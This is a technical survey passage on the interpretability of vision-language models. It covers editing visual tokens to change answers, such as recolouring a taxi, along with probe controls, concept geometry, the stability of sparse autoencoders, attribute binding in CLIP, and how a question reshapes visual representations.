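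Attention weights also only partly explain how the encoder's output leads to the answer. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the weights show which parts of the image the language model attends to, but not how it changes the image information as it produces a word. They also say that VisualScratchpad suits inspecting individual examples better than large automated experiments. Decoder-as-a-Probe could test some of the same explanations without a trained autoencoder, since a user can name "sitting" in a question and shift the person's tokens away from it. But the user has to suspect "sitting" first, whereas VisualScratchpad can reveal it without the user naming it.

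## What the edits show about how visual concepts are stored

After de Senneville and colleagues shifted the tokens on a yellow taxi, Qwen3-VL-4B described the taxi as pink. One might conclude that the model stores colour along the direction of the shift. For that to follow, five things would have to be true:

1. The words "yellow" and "pink" name the direction correctly.
2. Real yellow and pink objects differ along it, so an observer can read an object's colour from it.
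3. Moving along it changes the model's answers in the way the words predict.
4. Other concepts stay as they were.
5. No other part of the representation carries the colour.

A successful edit directly supports only the claim that moving along the direction changes the answer. Even that claim needs a control, and the other claims need their own tests.

### Testing each step

Methods that pick names from a list, such as TextSpan, return words even for a meaningless direction, so researchers need to compare the results with those from other word lists or random vectors. Ratings of the names are a weaker check because random dictionaries can score about as well as trained ones when software rates their interpretability, as Rocchi and colleagues point out.

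A feature's name can also be slightly wrong. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) edited language models with sparse autoencoders. They found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes represented beans and coffee beans instead, so strengthening it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time. To catch such errors, researchers have to test whether the feature behaves as its name implies on new inputs.

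A trained probe that identifies an object's colour from a model's representation may have learned the task itself instead of finding information the model had already computed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of research on language models, describes a control devised by Hewitt and Liang. It trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which the probe can learn only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*. Scores of 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones are weak evidence that the representation encodes colour, while 85% and 50% would be much stronger evidence. Directions computed from text alone have an advantage here because they are not fitted to labelled images.

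An edit can produce the predicted answer by damaging the representation. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) edited the visual tokens of simple shapes and compared the effects of their editing vectors with those of random vectors of the same length. At high strengths, random vectors sometimes changed a count from one to zero, or a "yes" to a "no". Both changes can happen because the edit has made an object unrecognisable, so Song and colleagues kept their edits below the strength at which random vectors started to produce them. Damage is a less likely explanation for the pink taxi, because the model had to name a specific new colour.

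*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes further tests, including checks of whether the effect grows with the edit's strength, whether reversing the edit reverses the effect, and whether the edit works on new inputs.

Specificity is hard to judge because some side effects are correct. If the model uses yellow paint as evidence that a car is a taxi, an edit that turns the car pink should also make "taxi" less likely. Instead of expecting no side effects, one could recolour the car in the photograph and check whether the edit changes the answers to questions about things other than colour by the same amount.

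The claim that nothing else carries the colour is the hardest to establish. If two attention heads can each supply enough evidence for "yellow", removing either one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant, but removing both changes the answer. If the model instead needs both heads, removing either one destroys the answer, so each seems to account for the whole effect, and the two effects add up to 200%. Patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activity, and *ObserverBench* (2026) notes that interactions between components can hide or inflate the result.

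Researchers can address this by removing components in combination and measuring indirect effects as well as direct ones. They can also test particular routes. For example, Du and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-VL suggests that information about the taxi's colour is unlikely to take an alternative route through the later entry points, but it doesn't rule out other directions within the same tokens.

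### Readable and used information

A hypothetical model represents each object with three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. For yellow objects, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and for pink objects they are both −1. The third number, $c$, is 0 for every real object. The model answers "yellow" if $b + 2c$ is positive and "pink" if it is negative.

| Number | Can a probe read colour from it? | Can editing it change the answer? |
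|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Yes | No |
| $b$ | Yes | Yes |
| $c$ | No | Yes |

Only $b$ both records the colour and determines the model's answer. A probe would be perfectly accurate using $a$ alone, although $a$ doesn't affect the answer, so probing alone can't distinguish $a$ from $b$. Editing alone isn't enough to distinguish $b$ from $c$ either, because changing $c$ from 0 to −1 changes a yellow object's score from 1 to −1 and makes the model answer "pink", even though no real object's colour affects $c$.

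This matters for Decoder-as-a-Probe because the method uses derivatives to find the direction that changes the answer most. In the example, that direction is (0, 1, 2), which changes $c$ twice as much as $b$. The most efficient edit would therefore mostly change $c$, which plays no part in how the model represents real colours.

De Senneville and colleagues have evidence that their directions do more than change the model's answer. The directions also identified attributes in real images, and tokens moved gradually along them as a drawing changed from yellow to red. Some part of each direction must therefore correspond to what the images show. One could measure the size of that part by splitting a direction into two components, one within the space of differences between real yellow and pink objects and the other at right angles to that space. Editing with each component separately would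 show which one changes the answer.

Studies of language models have found real cases like $a$. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the trained model's vectors. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech and projected out the probes' directions. Removing a property that probes could predict accurately did not always make the language model much worse.

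A probe can also find information that the model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, used a probe that predicted whether a subject and its verb were singular or plural. They adjusted a language model's vectors using the probe's derivatives, which improved the model's performance on examples that tested subject-verb agreement. A probe's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model uses a property, and finding out requires an intervention in each case.

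Bhalla and colleagues compared several such interventions on four language models, the largest with eight billion parameters. They tried to make the models mention ten simple topics, such as yoga, snow and the colour pink, in reply to 210 open-ended prompts. Their probes recognised every topic with 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but edits along the probes' directions had to be considerably larger than edits based on the logit lens to work reasonably well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned accidental patterns in their training sentences. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of the edits, which tended to make the text less coherent.

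Edits from sparse autoencoders moved the models' vectors in directions almost at right angles to those from the logit lens, even when both kinds of edit succeeded. This is possible because many directions can raise the same score. For example, if a score is $x + y$, moving along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises it, although the two directions are at right angles. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that its direction is the only one for the concept, or the one the model uses.

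The best method also depends on where it is applied. The logit lens worked well inside these language models, but the related embedding lens was almost useless for editing Qwen3-VL-4B's visual tokens.

### Directions, subspaces, cones and mixtures

Even a concept that passes all these tests could take several geometric forms. The possibilities predict different results when someone makes an edit stronger.

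| Form | What "yellow" would be | Effect of a stronger edit |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | An amount of one vector | More yellow, without limit |
| Attribute subspace | A position in a space of colours | Movement towards or past other colours |
| Cone | Non-negative amounts of one or more vectors | More yellow, but never less than none |
| Convex mixture | Closeness to a yellow landmark | More yellow up to the landmark, then less |

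*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a strict version of the idea that concepts are single directions, using DINOv2. In this version, a model has many more concept directions than numbers in its vectors, the directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and only a few are active at a time. If this were right, editing one concept would hardly disturb the others.

Because DINOv2 has no text encoder to name its directions, Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on its visual tokens, which have 768 numbers each. With only eight features active per token, the autoencoder accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the tokens, so sums of a few directions describe the tokens fairly well.

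But the directions overlapped more than random directions would, and some formed clusters, contrary to what the strict version predicts. The 100 features that mattered most for a given task, such as estimating depth, were more alike than randomly chosen features and mostly lay in a space of few dimensions. This supports the idea of subspaces, although these subspaces correspond to tasks rather than to attributes such as colour.

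Some pairs of features pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, including features for white and black shirts and for vertical and horizontal lines. But in CLIP's text embeddings, antonyms do not point in opposite directions. The results may differ because one concerns images and the other words, or because the models learned in different ways. In either case, moving backwards along a concept's direction may lead to a meaningful opposite for some concepts but not for others.

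Fel and colleagues also found that classification in DINOv2 relies on "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object. If an answering model has such features, an edit confined to a rabbit's tokens would leave some of the evidence for the rabbit in the background.

A cone is a looser description than a single direction because it lets several vectors contribute to one concept. Rocchi and colleagues used cones to test whether sparse autoencoders find concepts that people would recognise. They trained *concept bottleneck models*, which predict human-labelled concepts before choosing a class, and checked whether non-negative sums of an autoencoder's features could reproduce each concept's direction. They called the share these sums could reproduce *coverage*.

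Coverage was a poor measure by itself. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, an untrained autoencoder with random features had a coverage of 0.87, while the trained one had 0.01. A wide cone contains many directions whatever its vectors mean. In two dimensions, for example, a cone between vectors 10 degrees apart contains one direction in 36, but a cone between vectors 170 degrees apart contains almost half of them. When Rocchi and colleagues instead predicted how active the labelled concepts were in each image, the trained features explained 77% of the variation and the random ones 27%. Finding a text concept inside a dictionary's cone is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has captured the concept. Checking whether the features and the concept are active in the same images is more informative.

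Fel and colleagues propose convex mixtures as an alternative to directions that extend without limit. In their *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, the model has several groups of landmarks, which they call archetypes. One group might contain animals, another colours and another textures. A token takes a weighted average within each of a few groups, and its vector is the sum of those averages:

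$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $S$ is the set of active groups, $a_{ij}$ is landmark $j$ of group $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is its weight. A token on a brown rabbit would be close to "rabbit" in the animal group and "brown" in the colour group.

An invented example shows how this affects editing. Suppose the colour landmarks are yellow at (1, 0), red at (0, 1) and blue at (−1, −1), with orange halfway between yellow and red at (0.5, 0.5). Starting from yellow, an edit along (−1, 1) reaches red at a strength of 1. At a strength of 2 it reaches (−1, 2), which is as far from red as yellow is and lies outside the triangle that contains every colour. But the "red" score, measured along the edit's direction, keeps rising, from 1 at red to 3 at the end point. Judged by that score, the object would be even redder, although the vector no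 longer represents any colour.

Edits do fail in practice when they are too strong. Concept Lancet's green apple eventually stopped looking like an apple, and ProjectAway's captions turned into nonsense. This fits the mixture hypothesis, but it would also happen if colour were a single direction and later layers could not handle values far outside their training range. The gradual change from yellow to red in Qwen3-VL also fits both explanations, since it could be movement between two landmarks or along one direction.

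Fel and colleagues base the hypothesis partly on attention, in which each head outputs a weighted average of the vectors it reads and the model adds the heads' outputs together. But those vectors change from image to image, whereas the landmarks in the hypothesis are fixed. The residual stream also contains the outputs of MLPs, which are not averages of this kind. They also cite DINOv2's training, which compares images with large sets of learned prototypes. CLIP's training has no such prototypes, so there is less reason to expect fixed landmarks in CLIP.

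One could compare the hypotheses more directly by moving a yellow object's tokens part of the way towards those of a real red object, then the same distance past them. If colour is a mixture, the model's confidence in "red" should peak near the real object and fall beyond it. The fall should begin while the model still answers unrelated questions normally.

These geometric forms don't show which components produce a concept. Several of CLIP's late attention heads can write colour, and they could all write it along the same direction. Fel and colleagues found that each of DINOv2's features is spread over many of the 768 numbers in a vector. A concept can therefore be one direction and still be distributed over many heads and numbers. An edit to the finished embedding can remove that direction in one step, whichever heads wrote it.

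### How repeatable learned concepts are

If sparse autoencoders revealed the model's own concepts, retraining one should produce the same features. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues tested this with SigLIP2 in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025). They trained five autoencoders on the same embeddings, each with 4,096 features and a different random starting point. They paired the features of one autoencoder with those of another so that the pairs were as similar as possible, and averaged the similarities.

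The average similarity was only 0.16, where 1 means identical features. But most features were hardly ever active. The 512 most active ones accounted for about 99% of total activity, and their average similarity was 0.92. The instability therefore comes mainly from rare features.

This is reassuring for common concepts but less so for editing, where a user may want to change something rare or specific. A feature for an unusual shade might appear in one autoencoder but not the next, so an edit that uses it would depend on the random starting point. Even the stable features may reflect the data as well as the model, because all the embeddings came from COCO. If most COCO pictures of buses also show streets, every autoencoder may learn the same mixture of bus and street. Training on different photographs would help separate the influence of the data from that of the model.

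Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the proportion of images to captions. This strongly affected how many image and text features the autoencoders found, but the most active features stayed much the same.

Another way to make features more stable is to restrict what an autoencoder can learn. Fel and colleagues required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real token vectors, which keeps it within the range of vectors that the model produces. Features made stable this way still need an editing test, since the restriction could make every autoencoder learn the same wrong features.

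Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that almost every feature in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 was active for images alone or for text alone. Yet many of the features were nearly at right angles to the directions that separate images from text. An image feature and a text feature can therefore point in similar directions even though they are never active for the same input.

To find such pairs, they calculated a *bridge score* by multiplying how strongly two features are active together on matching images and captions by the cosine between the features' directions. Suppose an image feature for yellow has an activity of 0.5 whenever a text feature for "yellow" has an activity of 0.4 in the caption. If the cosine between their directions is 0.6, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the cosine is zero, the score is also zero, even if the features are often active together. A text direction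 for "yellow" should be more useful for editing images when a pair like this has a high cosine.

### Which colour belongs to which object

A sum of concepts faces a particular problem when an image contains several objects. If the embedding of one object is $u_0$ plus a part for its colour and a part for its shape, a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere gives

$$2u_0 + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{sphere}}$$

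A scene with a blue cube and a red sphere gives the same sum. If CLIP's embeddings were sums of this kind, CLIP could not tell the two scenes apart, and an edit from red to green could not specify which object to recolour. Matching each attribute to its object is called *binding*.

Real embeddings may contain an extra part for each combination. If $\varepsilon_{\text{red cube}}$ is whatever the embedding of a red cube contains beyond the sum of its parts, the difference between the two scenes is

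$$(\varepsilon_{\text{red cube}} + \varepsilon_{\text{blue sphere}}) - (\varepsilon_{\text{blue cube}} + \varepsilon_{\text{red sphere}})$$

These extra parts contain all the information about binding, and they can be small when the sum of attributes reproduces most of the embedding.

Even if both of CLIP's encoders keep this information, CLIP may be unable to use it. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the embeddings of the two images, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ those of their captions. To match both images correctly, CLIP needs $I_1$ to be closer to $T_1$ than to $T_2$, and $I_2$ to be closer to $T_2$ than to $T_1$. The two margins add up to

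$$(I_1 - I_2)^\top (T_1 - T_2)$$

If the images differ by (0, 0.2) and the captions by (0.2, 0), the margins sum to zero, so they can't both be positive. A probe trained on either the image embeddings or the captions could separate the two scenes perfectly, but CLIP would still fail to match both images to their captions. A text-driven edit would also fail, because it would move the image along a direction in which the two images don't differ.

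CLIP often confuses captions that contain the same concepts in different arrangements, as if each caption were an unordered bag of words. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced ARO, a benchmark that tests CLIP on attributes, relations and word order. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, October 2025) offers a theory of why CLIP's training allows these errors.

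"A red cube and a blue sphere" describes the same scene as "a blue sphere and a red cube", so a good text encoder can give both captions the same embedding. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, another encoder fits the training objective equally well but also gives this embedding to mixtures of the two captions, such as "a red sphere and a blue cube", which describes a different scene. Training on this objective therefore doesn't favor the encoder that tells the scenes apart. They prove similar results for replacing a word and for adding one, such as "no" before "flowers".

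The proof shows that a bad encoder can exist, but not that CLIP learned one. It is most convincing for combinations that rarely appear in the training data. If the data often included both scenes with their correct captions, an encoder that confused the captions would match some of them to the wrong image, which would raise the loss.

Chen and colleagues looked for signs of such an encoder by measuring how far apart the embeddings of correct and altered captions were. They used the $\mathcal{A}$-distance, which usually runs from 0, when a classifier can't separate two groups, to 2, when it separates them perfectly. For swapped words, the distance was 1.06 before training on altered captions and 1.91 afterwards. They take the low starting value as a sign that the encoder barely distinguished the captions, but on the usual scale, 1.06 means that a classifier could separate them about 76% of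 the time. The text encoder therefore seems to have kept some information about the swap, although the classifier may have relied partly on altered captions sounding less natural.

Training a CLIP-type model to reject altered captions helps, but swaps remain difficult. NegCLIP and TripletCLIP both use this approach. Trained on about 12 million image–text pairs, NegCLIP scored 77.84% when the altered caption named a different object, but only 62.31% when it swapped two attributes. TripletCLIP scored 83.66% and 63.66% on the same two tests. Guessing between the correct and the altered caption would score 50%. When Chen and colleagues added captions with two successive alterations to the training data, the scores for swapped attributes rose by only about one point.

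A model that answers in words can bind colours to objects more easily, because the tokens on the cube can contain "red" and "cube", while those on the sphere contain "blue" and "sphere". Each token can then be a sum of its attributes, and its position shows which attributes belong together. The additive account may therefore be adequate for one object's tokens even though it fails for an embedding of a whole scene.

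### When the question changes the image's representation

In all these accounts, the model uses a fixed representation of the image when it answers. This is accurate for CLIP's image embeddings, and for the visual tokens in a question-answering model if the image comes before the question. In August 2026, Song and colleagues showed that it isn't accurate when the question comes first.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, mostly with synthetic images of coloured shapes. Each image came after a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?" Probes were trained on an object's visual tokens to predict whether the question referred to that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, their accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance in every layer when the text before the image was empty or only described shapes, so the question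 had marked the relevant object's tokens.

To test whether the model used this mark, Song and colleagues averaged the difference between an object's tokens when a question referred to it and when it didn't. Adding the resulting vector to one object's tokens and subtracting it from another's made the model answer about the wrong object. The edits worked about 60% of the time on counting questions and almost always on yes-or-no and position questions. Vectors from one task usually worked on the others, but vectors from position questions worked poorly for counting. Vectors from the synthetic images also worked on photographs from COCO.

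This gives another possible explanation for a successful colour edit. Suppose an image contains a red circle and a blue triangle, and an edit changes the model's answer from "red" to "blue". The edit may have recoloured the circle, or it may have made the model answer about the triangle. Asking for the object's shape as well as its colour would distinguish the two. This alternative explanation applies to the pink taxi only if something else in the photograph was pink.

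The question also changed how strongly the tokens represented each attribute. Song and colleagues computed directions for colours and shapes from images without any text, then measured tokens along those directions. An instruction to focus on shape moved tokens further along the direction for the object's own shape, and an instruction to focus on colour moved them further along the direction for its colour. When the question asked about the nearer of two overlapping shapes, that shape's attributes became stronger, even though the question named neither its colour nor its form. Tokens moved little along the directions for colours and shapes absent from the image, so they had not simply become larger in every direction.

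Song and colleagues tested whether these changes affect answers by freezing the relevant object's tokens after a chosen layer. The model became less confident in the correct colour, even when they froze the tokens only in the last few layers. But freezing prevents every later change to those tokens, so the loss of confidence could come from something other than the strengthened attributes. In a more specific test, adding or subtracting a colour's direction at the relevant object affected the model's confidence much more than doing so at another object in the same image.

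The vision encoder does not receive the question, so the visual tokens enter the language model in the same state whatever the user asks. The question changes them in later layers. Anyone making a claim about where a model stores "yellow" therefore has to specify the layer and whether the question came before or after the image.

The order of the question and image also affects how researchers should test edits. If a question about shape comes before the image, the model may weaken the colour information in the visual tokens. An edit to colour may then seem to have few side effects only because the model is using little colour information. Repeating the test with the image first would keep the visual tokens the same for every question, so any remaining difference would have to come from how the model processes them.
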